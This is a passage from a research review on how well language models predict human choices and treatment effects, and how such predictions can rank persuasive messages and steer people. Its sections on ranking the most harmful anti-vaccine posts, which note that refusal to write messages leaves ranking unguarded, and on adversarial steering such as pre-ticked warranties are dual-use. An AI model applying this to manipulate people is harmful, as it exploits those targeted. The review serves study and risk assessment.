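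When GPT-4.1 was instructed to be biased, agreement fell to seven of 12, or 58 percent. It had already shown every bias that people showed, so more bias couldn't add correct answers, and false alarms rose from three to five. In the clearest case, the investment problem, people showed almost no status quo bias, but GPT-4.1 now kept the status quo nearly every time. Status quo bias was one of the biases listed in the instruction, and GPT-4.1 showed it whether or not people did.

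Although the figure fell from 75 to 58 percent, the effect sizes on the rescue and transport problems came much closer to the human ones. The instruction may also have helped the model match how the effects changed in people between easy and demanding conversations. Pilli and Nallur ranked the six problems by how much the effect changed in people, and again by how much it changed in the model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.60 under the neutral instruction and 0.77 under the biased one, but with only six problems, even the higher figure falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

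The newer GPT-5 did worse. With the neutral instruction, it agreed with people in only four of the 12 combinations, fewer than it would have by always giving the same answer, and its effects tended to change in the opposite direction from people's. The small GPT-4.1-mini agreed in ten. Six problems are too few to rank models confidently. The next section describes a broader test of forecasts of group effects, based on an archive of 70 experiments.

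### Digital twins of particular people

A few demographic details and a short chat may have been too little information for GPT-4.1 to predict individuals well. Digital twins are language models that receive a large amount of information about one person and answer new questions as that person would.

The first results were encouraging. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on a standard American social survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. Toubia and colleagues built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions and reported an accuracy of 72 percent. People reproduced their own answers about 82 percent of the time, so the relative accuracy was 88 percent. Neither study's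 figures show how well a model would have done without the personal information, and the second set of twins replicated only about half of the experimental effects that people showed.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people behind the second set of twins to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, then put the same questions to the twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with its person's earlier answers, including those from 16 experiments on heuristics and biases. To calculate accuracy, they divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have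 twins that do the same.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. The 500 answers added no significant accuracy beyond 14 demographic facts. They raised the correlation to 0.197, but this is still weak, because the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

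Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. That is enough for some purposes, such as when a marketer wants to know which customers are most likely to respond to an offer.

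The twins' group averages were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculated that you could expect about the same error from asking ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with answers from 650 participants. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, matched the correlation that this model reached with about 180 participants. That is a real achievement for such a hard task, although the twins are still far from replicating any individual's mind.

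Peng and colleagues identify five systematic distortions in the twins. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model without personal information than to those of the people they represented. Another is stereotyping, meaning the twins rely too much on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' answers than to the real people's.

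This evidence is a stronger objection to using twins as simulated people than to using them as forecasters. Good forecasts of an uncertain outcome should vary less than the outcome itself. If the best available forecast correlates at 0.2 with people's answers, the forecasts with the smallest squared error have only a fifth of the spread of those answers. A twin that stays near the average may therefore be predicting sensibly, even though a population of such twins would be a poor substitute for a human sample.

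Twins showed representation bias in that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They also showed ideological bias. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of their human counterparts. The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, matters most for predicting bias. Twins tended to give the right answer to factual questions that people got wrong, and to choose the option that requires stronger quantitative intuition.

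### Do models still expect people to be too rational?

Liu and colleagues had already reported hyper-rationality as their main finding in 2024. On a large dataset of human choices between gambles, the models' answers were closer to expected value than people's choices were. Liu and colleagues also had the models infer what someone wants from their choices. These inferences correlated strongly with people's own, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models seemed to have learned how people expect each other to behave rather than how they actually behave.

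Later tests also found errors in the opposite direction. With the neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 showed more bias than people did on Pilli and Nallur's problems. The twins erred in both directions. They showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing) on a classic published problem but none on a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic problem and its result were in the models' training data.

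This would also explain GPT-4.1's exaggerated biases, since Pilli and Nallur adapted all six of their problems from published experiments. But familiarity can't be the only factor, because the twins failed to reproduce two effects that marketing researchers have written about since the 1980s. These are the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of one option makes that option more popular, and the compromise effect, in which people favor the middle option.

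The claim that language models overestimate human rationality is therefore too general. The same model may overstate a bias in a textbook problem and miss one in an unfamiliar problem, so its results on classic problems are weak evidence of how well it would predict people's choices on others.

### Centaur

One way to correct both errors is to train a model on what people chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, trial by trial, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover memory, learning, planning and decision-making, so the dataset is only partly about the classic biases.

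Centaur is Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on this text. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and added a set of new ones 0.15 percent as large. They trained the new parameters in a single pass through the data, which took about five days on one processor. Only the words that recorded a participant's response counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

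Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialized cognitive models, such as prospect theory for gambles and learning models for repeated choices. They measured accuracy by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 50 percent to each of two options scores 0.69, and a model that is always certain and right scores 0.

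| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known type of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 for new participants means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in every experiment but one. It also remained more accurate when a story about spaceships looking for treasure was changed to one about magic carpets, and when people chose among three options in a task that it had been trained on with only two.

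Centaur predicted people's answers to the logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, but still poorly. Its score of 1.65 corresponds to a typical probability of 19 percent for the answer a person chose, about what random guessing among five options would give. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which usually gives five options per question.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulations of human behavior, suggests where this kind of training helps. It sorted questions by how much people disagreed about the answer. The version of Llama trained as a chat assistant scored best where most people agreed and worse as answers became more varied, while Centaur showed the opposite pattern. Many biased choices divide people fairly evenly, which puts a model that has learned to give one good answer at a disadvantage.

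### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence

In most of these tests, Centaur was given everything a person had done so far and predicted the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose someone chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first machine pays out more often until halfway through, when the odds reverse, and a few trials later the person switches to the second. After the first trial, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once, when the person switches. But if the same model plays the game on its own, it will never switch.

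Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this game and found some of the same weakness. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played on its own, it responded to the reversal less clearly. In some runs it never changed machines. This evidence is limited because the choices Centaur had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people.

Their second game used human data. People explore an uncertain machine more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this difference when it played on its own. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do, and a specialized model beat it at both predicting and playing.

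Binz and colleagues had also run the exploration game, with a more favorable result. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, and a model can match people's total while exploring at different times than they do, but the teams still disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do. In another task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur reproduced the spread of human strategies, from planning ahead to repeating choices that had been rewarded.

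How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A psychologist who wants to replace participants with simulated ones needs a model that behaves like a person from start to finish. A chatbot that watches its user and only has to predict their next decision has an easier task.

### Shortcuts and missing mechanisms

A model could also predict choices without taking the task into account. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a January 2026 study that tested this by removing the task information from Centaur's input, or replacing the instructions with misleading ones, while keeping the record of what participants had done. Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the specialized cognitive models. People's earlier choices evidently contain patterns that help predict later ones, whatever the task is. A forecast that relies on those patterns may fail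 when a person faces a new problem with no record of earlier choices, as is usual in experiments on framing or anchoring.

This doesn't show that Centaur ignores instructions altogether, and the test with three options shows that it can carry something over to a changed task. It does show that beating a cognitive model is weak evidence of understanding one. (Live Science also gives Centaur's accuracy as up to 64 percent across a series of experiments. In Binz and colleagues' paper, that accuracy comes from a single test with economic games.)

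Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce data like that as readily as human data, so its success explains nothing about the mind. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed to Centaur's superhuman digit recall and reaction times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the pattern of human errors in a planning task, but notes that it has no explicit mechanism for the planning the task is supposed to measure.

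The published paper answers some of this criticism. Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur does not predict just anything. In the economic games, it predicted human responses 64 percent of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35 percent of the time. This test covers only the current Centaur, and Orr and colleagues are concerned with what the same method could learn from other data, so their objection stands. The published paper also presents Centaur as a step toward a unified theory and a tool for finding one. According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier draft made the stronger claim that Centaur was the first unified model of human cognition.

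A model used only for forecasting doesn't need to represent the mechanism behind what it predicts. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold. But people trust AlphaFold because it predicts accurately, and a model of human choice has to meet the same standard.

### New conditions

Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, show how a standard test can give false confidence in a model's predictions. Researchers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they left out of training. For example, a study might measure mental performance after no, moderate or severe sleep loss. If the test cases are a random sample, the training data include people from all three groups, and the model only has to recognize which group a new case resembles. If the whole severe group is left out of training,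 a model that works by similarity will predict about the same performance as after moderate sleep loss and miss the further decline.

Schlegelmilch and Dome demonstrated the problem with small language models that turn text into numbers, combined with ordinary regression. One model used written descriptions of 777 diseases to predict how severe people would judge them to be. When they held out a random third of the diseases, its predictions for that third had a correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments. When they instead held out the most severe or the least severe third, the predictions went badly wrong and the average trend reversed. This is a harsh test, because it withholds exactly the range of outcomes that the model must predict. They did not test Centaur, a much larger model, in this way.

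They also trained a model to predict choices in the exploration game, and it predicted 71.7 percent of held-out cases correctly. But it greatly exaggerated the difference between the two conditions, which is the effect the game is designed to measure. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error with framing. A model can therefore predict individual choices fairly well and still badly misestimate a treatment effect.

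*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) favors models like Centaur but accepts that researchers must keep checking them against human data held out from training. It proposes using the models to generate data for candidate theories, with that check between generating the data and using it.

Training a language model on past experiments seems to help it predict the results of new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 social science experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on it and compared its predicted distributions of answers with the real ones. For entirely new studies, its predictions matched the real distributions 26 percent better than those of the same model without the training, and 13 percent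 better than GPT-4o's. For new conditions within studies that the model had partly seen, the improvement was 71 percent.

Both are improvements over another model, so they don't measure how close the forecasts came to the truth. The gap between them fits Schlegelmilch and Dome's argument, since a new condition in a familiar study usually resembles the study's other conditions. A company that already runs experiments on its customers could therefore expect better forecasts for its next variation than someone who asks the same model about a situation nobody has studied.

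## Predicting which messages will move people, including harmful ones

A campaign choosing among messages needs to know which one has the largest average effect, and models have been better at predicting this than at predicting what individuals will do. The main evidence is a 2026 study in Nature by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 predict the results. Their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used an earlier version of the collection, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

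### From simulated respondents to a predicted effect

Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material from one condition of an experiment and the survey question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They did this for a representative range of people in each condition and compared the answers across conditions. For example, if simulated respondents who read an argument for a policy rate their support at 58 out of 100 on average, and those who don't read it average 52, the predicted effect is 6 points. If real participants average 48 and 45, the actual effect is 3 points.

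In this invented example, GPT-4 overestimates by 10 points in one condition and by 7 in the other. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the 7 points of error they share, so the predicted effect is off by only 3. This is one reason a model can be poor at predicting what people will answer but fairly good at predicting how a message will change their answers.

In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues reported that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali reanalyzed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons that tested a stated hypothesis.

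GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. That is a fairly demanding comparison, because averaging many people's guesses removes much of their individual error. The working paper had said that GPT-4 equaled or surpassed human forecasters, so the published claim is slightly more modest. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. So GPT-4 and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes.

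### Results GPT-4 could not have read

Many of the 70 studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could check whether the model was only recalling published results. The correlation remained high for studies not published or posted by the cutoff date (0.90 in the working paper, slightly higher than for the whole archive). Open-weight models also made accurate predictions.

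Memory of particular results therefore can't explain GPT-4's accuracy, though familiarity with the topics and style of question may still have helped. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. The study compared ratings rather than treatment effects, and an error that affects both conditions equally would cancel out when the effect is calculated.

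### The right order and the wrong size

According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. Such predictions can still correlate highly with the real effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1.

But by the usual measure of error, those predictions are no better than assuming that none of the messages works. If a message's true effect is 4 points, predicting 8 gives an error of 4, and so does predicting zero. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's real predictions were close to this case, with a mean squared error only 10 percent lower than that of predicting zero every time. When they rescaled the predictions for each study, using a factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66 percent lower, because the original predictions were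 informative but on the wrong scale.

Shao and colleagues also found that GPT-4's predictions were demonstrably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect in 58 of 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero met this standard in 72, because many of the human effects were small. However, GPT-4 met it in 16 comparisons where zero did not. A model that ignored the messages but made equally noisy predictions would be expected to do so in only one or two. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the content of the experiments, but its unadjusted predictions were unreliable estimates of the effect sizes.

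The reason the effects come out too large is less certain. One plausible explanation is that a simulated respondent always takes in the whole message, while a real participant may skim it or be distracted. Simulated people may also be too alike. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to make some answers look nearly universal. A slight tendency in the population can then become a large average effect, as probably happened with GPT-4.1 on Pilli and Nallur's framing problems.

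Exaggeration doesn't seem inevitable. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change, and they detected no overestimation. On one measure, the simulated participants responded too little: their beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real participants.

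It may also help to ask models for the effect directly, instead of having them simulate people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans researchers had registered before running their experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The models couldn't search the web, and the results had come out after their training data ended. For the most recent papers, Vivalt fitted a line relating the reported effects to the forecasts. A slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average, and the slopes for the three newest models were between 0.86 and 0.90.

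Without any rescaling, the best of these models, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021 on 862 questions from 21 papers, 47 percent lower than the 0.040 from always predicting zero. On the same questions, predicting the average effect in the other papers gave an error of 0.035, and the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030. Vivalt's experiments differ from those in the Nature archive, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from better models and how much from the direct question.

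### Fifteen megastudies

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on a single sample, using the same objectively measured outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with these effects than with those in the 70 survey experiments, but about as strongly as experts' pooled forecasts did.

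The lower correlations matter because a megastudy is closer to the problem a campaign faces. A high correlation across many different experiments can come partly from knowing which topics move people. Suppose two messages about an obscure regulation shift opinion by 1 and 2 points, and two messages about a little-known candidate shift it by 9 and 10. A forecaster who predicts 2 and 1 for the first pair and 10 and 9 for the second gets a correlation of 0.97 across all four, despite picking the worse message in both pairs. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) also notes that much of the evidence for these forecasts is correlations pooled across many studies.

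Part of the decline may also come from noise in the human results. Each measured effect is the true effect plus sampling error, and no forecaster can predict the error. When the sampling error is as large as the spread of the true effects, a forecast that correlates at 0.5 with the true effects will correlate at only about 0.35 with the measured ones, since 0.5 × √(1/2) ≈ 0.35. Treatments in a megastudy often differ only slightly, which worsens the problem. The experts faced the same noise, so comparison with them is a fairer test than the correlation alone.

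Evidence from other field experiments is encouraging but harder to interpret. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature. As with the predictions about individuals, that percentage means little without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. Their system was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are also common subjects of political persuasion.

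### Ranking anti-vaccine posts

In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether someone could use these predictions to do harm. They had GPT-4 predict which social media posts would most lower people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine, using posts whose effects had already been measured in an experiment. The five posts it predicted would be most harmful had lowered intentions by 2.77 points in that experiment.

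GPT-4 chose the five posts without access to their measured effects, so chance errors in the measurements should roughly cancel, provided that it hadn't learned the results in training. If Hewitt and colleagues had instead picked the five posts with the worst measured effects, some would have looked bad by chance, and the average would have overstated the harm. The 2.77 points include whatever damage an average post in the collection did, so only the difference between the chosen posts and that average measures the value of GPT-4's ranking. The figure is also a change in what people said they intended to do, which may be larger than the change in how many got vaccinated.

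The Nature version keeps the misuse test and lists misuse among the risks the study assessed. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. Refusing to write them would do little to stop a person who already has 90 posts from the internet, so safeguards would also have to cover ranking and testing messages.

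The same procedure can help a health agency. Ashokkumar and colleagues list pilot testing and selecting interventions among its applications. An agency with 90 drafts of a vaccination reminder could reverse the sign in the calculation and pick the five predicted to raise vaccination intentions most.

### How much a ranking is worth

The value of a ranking can be worked out if the predicted and true effects follow a joint normal distribution. Let r be the correlation between the predictions and the true effects, and σ the standard deviation of the true effects, which is the spread between messages. A message whose prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction then has an expected true effect rσz above the average true effect. Averaging over the chosen messages gives

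expected gain = r × σ × i

where i, the selection intensity, is the average z of the messages chosen. For the best 5 of 90, i is about 2.0. With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of one point, the gain is 0.5 × 1 × 2.0 = 1.0 point over picking messages at random. A perfect forecaster would gain 2.0 points, so a correlation of 0.5 is enough for half of the possible benefit.

The formula doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If a model doubles every predicted effect, r and i stay the same, the same five messages rank highest, and the gain is still one point. GPT-4's main weakness, the scale of its predictions, therefore doesn't affect someone who is only choosing messages from a list. It does matter to someone deciding whether a campaign is worth paying for, because a predicted gain of 6 points may justify the cost when the real gain of 3 does not.

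The table gives the expected gain in points from choosing the best five messages, again with a spread of one point.

| Correlation with true effects | Best 5 of 90 | Best 5 of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Choosing from ten times as many candidate messages raises the gain by only about 40 percent, though a language model can easily write that many. The gain rises in direct proportion to the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The spread of the messages' actual effects matters just as much. If the candidates were 900 slight variations on one message, their effects would be nearly the same, and choosing among them would gain little however good the predictions were.

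Combining forecasts from people and a model can also help. Suppose each set of forecasts correlates at 0.5 with the true effects and at 0.5 with the other set. Their average, after putting both on the same scale, correlates at about 0.58 with the true effects, which raises the gain for the best 5 of 90 to roughly 1.15 points.

Testing the messages on people instead of using a model would take a large sample. Suppose that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 people per message, each average has a standard error of 3 points, three times the true spread between messages, and the measured ranking correlates at only 0.32 with the true one. Matching a model with a correlation of 0.5 would take 300 people per message, or 27,000 for all 90. Even matching a correlation of 0.3 would take about 8,000 in total. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* makes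 the related point that estimates from pilot studies have long been known to be too noisy even for planning the size of the main trial.

These numbers are invented, and the correlation of 0.5 is assumed for a set of competing messages, where the evidence is weaker than for the archive as a whole. Still, they suggest that, for very little money, a model could produce a ranking comparable to one from a test on 27,000 people. A large company or a government can afford such a test, but most campaigns, charities and scammers can't.

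The assumption of normality could also fail. Vivalt found a long tail of unusually large effects in economics experiments. If a few messages are similarly far more powerful than the rest, a model that ranks them near the top would yield a larger gain than the formula predicts, and a model that misses them would yield a smaller one.

### Beyond American surveys

The 70 experiments measured what Americans reported about themselves in surveys, mostly after reading something. An attitude measured a few minutes after a message may not last, and someone who reports a stronger intention to get vaccinated may never make the appointment. A model that predicts survey answers well could be identifying messages that people like to agree with. The megastudies and Vivalt's economics experiments extend somewhat beyond such surveys, and they suggest that models keep a useful part of their accuracy. *Synthetic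 Participants for Real Interventions* tests this more directly by comparing simulated results with two field trials of vaccination uptake.

The predictions also give little information about who will respond most to a message. GPT-4 predicted average effects broadly well within demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples, but it was weak at predicting how effects differed between groups. Predicting these differences is harder. If a message raises support by 3.0 points among women and 3.5 among men, a prediction of 3.2 for both is nearly right for each group but gives no information about the difference. A campaign needs that information to tailor messages to each audience, though not to choose one message for everybody. Smith found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups in their survey answers, so a campaign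 that trusted them might tailor messages to differences that barely exist.

The evidence on cognitive biases is indirect. The 2024 archive contained no experiments from cognitive psychology or behavioral economics, the two fields that produced most of the classic work on framing, anchoring and loss aversion. A persuasive post may well exploit a bias, for example by presenting a rare side effect as a loss the reader could have avoided. It may also work by giving a reason, citing a trusted source or supplying a fact the reader didn't know. GPT-4 can rank such posts correctly without identifying why they persuade, and the measured effects don't show why either. The archive therefore supports the claim that models can find messages that move people, but it doesn't show how often those messages work through an error in reasoning.

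## Using a model of human choice to steer people

Steering means choosing what a person sees so that a particular choice becomes more likely. Someone who has a model of human choice can do this by running it on every situation they could create and picking the one with the best expected result. As a formula,

s* = argmaxₛ Σₐ P(a | s) × V(a)

where s is a situation, a is a choice the person might make, P(a | s) is the model's probability of that choice in that situation, and V(a) is what the choice is worth to whoever is deciding. The sum covers all the possible choices, and argmax picks the situation for which it is largest. When a campaign ranks existing messages, each message is one s.

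Engineers would like a ready-made model of human choice. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) recall that colleagues asked them for an up-to-date model of human behavior to plug into a control system, and they had to reply that none exists. A useful model would have to be accurate and also hold in new settings, but theories have tended to sacrifice one for the other. A list of biases predicts well in the settings where psychologists found them, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate somewhere else.

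### One default, two products

Suppose a model predicts that 40 percent of people will sign up for something if they have to tick a box, and 75 percent if the box is already ticked. An employer applies this to a savings plan worth $600 a year to a typical worker. If V is the worker's gain, the expected value per worker is 0.40 × 600 = $240 with an empty box and 0.75 × 600 = $450 with a ticked one, so an employer following the formula would use the ticked box.

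A shop applies the same prediction to a $60 warranty that never pays out. If V is the shop's revenue, the empty box is worth $24 per customer and the ticked box $45, so the formula again selects the ticked box. If the shop counted the customer's loss instead, V would be −$60, the values would be −$24 and −$45, and the formula would select the empty box. All three calculations use the same predicted effect of 35 percentage points and differ only in their objective.

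As with ranking messages, an exaggerated prediction doesn't change what the employer and the shop decide. They would tick the box even if the true effect were 10 points. A more accurate model gives its user more power to steer people only when it leads the user to choose a different situation, which is more likely when there are many options or when each step affects the next.

Steering can also serve the public against the wishes of the person steered. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) uses prospect theory to plan police patrols that would leave opportunistic offenders with as little reward as possible. In its introductory example, a person chooses between two actions with expected rewards of 2.3 and 2.5. Under prospect theory, the person perceives these as 2.07 and 1.86, so the worse action looks better. The model also assumes that people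 choose each action in proportion to its perceived value. This person would therefore take the worse action 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for someone who saw the true values. The bias raises the chance of the choice the police want by about five percentage points, but only in theory, because Wu and colleagues tested their patrol plans in simulation.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

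In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small neural network to predict the choices of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network toward a goal. The adversary used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program comes to favor the actions that earn it reward. This took far more trials than people could have supplied, so the researchers trained the adversary on the network instead. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

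In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square by deciding when each would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about people's responses.

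The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the partner could return part of the tripled amount. The partner was an adversary, trained either to earn as much as possible or to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People behind the model | People tested | Result |
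|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time (50% would be no preference) |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, selfish partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more than a fair or random partner |
| Investment, fair partner | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a selfish or random partner |

All these differences were statistically significant, but they vary in importance. A 70 percent preference between two equally good squares is a large effect. The 2.2 extra errors came in a task with 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest, although they consider any effect an achievement in such a simple task.

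The investment game is the closest real test of the point about defaults. Both partners used the same model of people, and changing the objective turned a program that exploited trust into one that shared the proceeds. But fairness here meant equal earnings, which isn't the same as doing the best for the participant.

The adversary for the squares did better in simulation, where it steered the network to the target 76.4 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those the network learned from. A drop is also to be expected more generally, because a search for the best prediction tends to find the model's mistakes, and an adversary searches very thoroughly. Suppose ten versions of a web page each lead 50 percent of visitors to buy, and a model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of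 the ten predictions will be about 58 percent on average, but only 50 percent of visitors to that page will buy. An adversary may also create situations unlike any in the ordinary data, where the model is least reliable.

An adversary trained against the wrong model of choice did much worse. Dezfouli and colleagues trained this one against Q-learning, a standard rule that estimates each option's value from past rewards and favors the option with the higher estimate. Against the network trained on people's choices, it steered only 58.1 percent of choices to the target.

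Dezfouli and colleagues describe the weaknesses these adversaries exploit as implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases, but they leave the connection to future research. Their experiments show that a program can find and use regularities in how people learn from rewards. Those regularities are quite different from biases such as framing or anchoring.

### Quantitative models against intuition

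The two-squares task came from an academic contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit ways of allocating the rewards and promised to test them on people. The contest compared choice architecture with choice engineering. Choice architecture, the method behind "nudges," relies on qualitative principles, such as the strong influence of first impressions. Choice engineering uses a quantitative model to search for the best design. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules with 25 rewards on each side over 100 trials, too many to compare by intuition.

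Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a chooser that followed Q-learning. The table shows the share of choices that went to the target.

| Basis of the design | Fixed in advance | Adapted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
| Simple intuition | 55% | none |
| Wrong model (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |

The correct model easily beat intuition in these simulations, but the wrong one, CATIE, did slightly worse. CATIE combines several tendencies, including inertia and a response to trends.

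With real people, however, a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective, significantly ahead of those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone, according to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, an announcement of the results. That result seems to cover only the schedules fixed in advance. The CATIE schedule's margin over the best intuitive design was also small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a competing team, puts the team's own intuitive schedule at about 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner.

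The same team won the contest outright with a program that adapted to each participant. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that participants chose the program's target 69.8 percent of the time, a higher rate than for any other entry, fixed or adaptive. Of the contest's 3,521 participants, 262 faced this program. The team based it on the qualitative idea that people like a regular pattern and will stay with an option that offers one, and did not use a fitted model of choice.

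This result fits poorly with the view that power over people comes mainly from predictive accuracy. An adaptive program based on a hunch about human psychology did about as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on data from 484 people, which reached 70 percent on the same kind of task, though with different participants. The result doesn't prove that intuition beats models either, because the winning program could respond to each choice and the CATIE schedule couldn't. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also needed a correct prediction about people, though not a numerical one.

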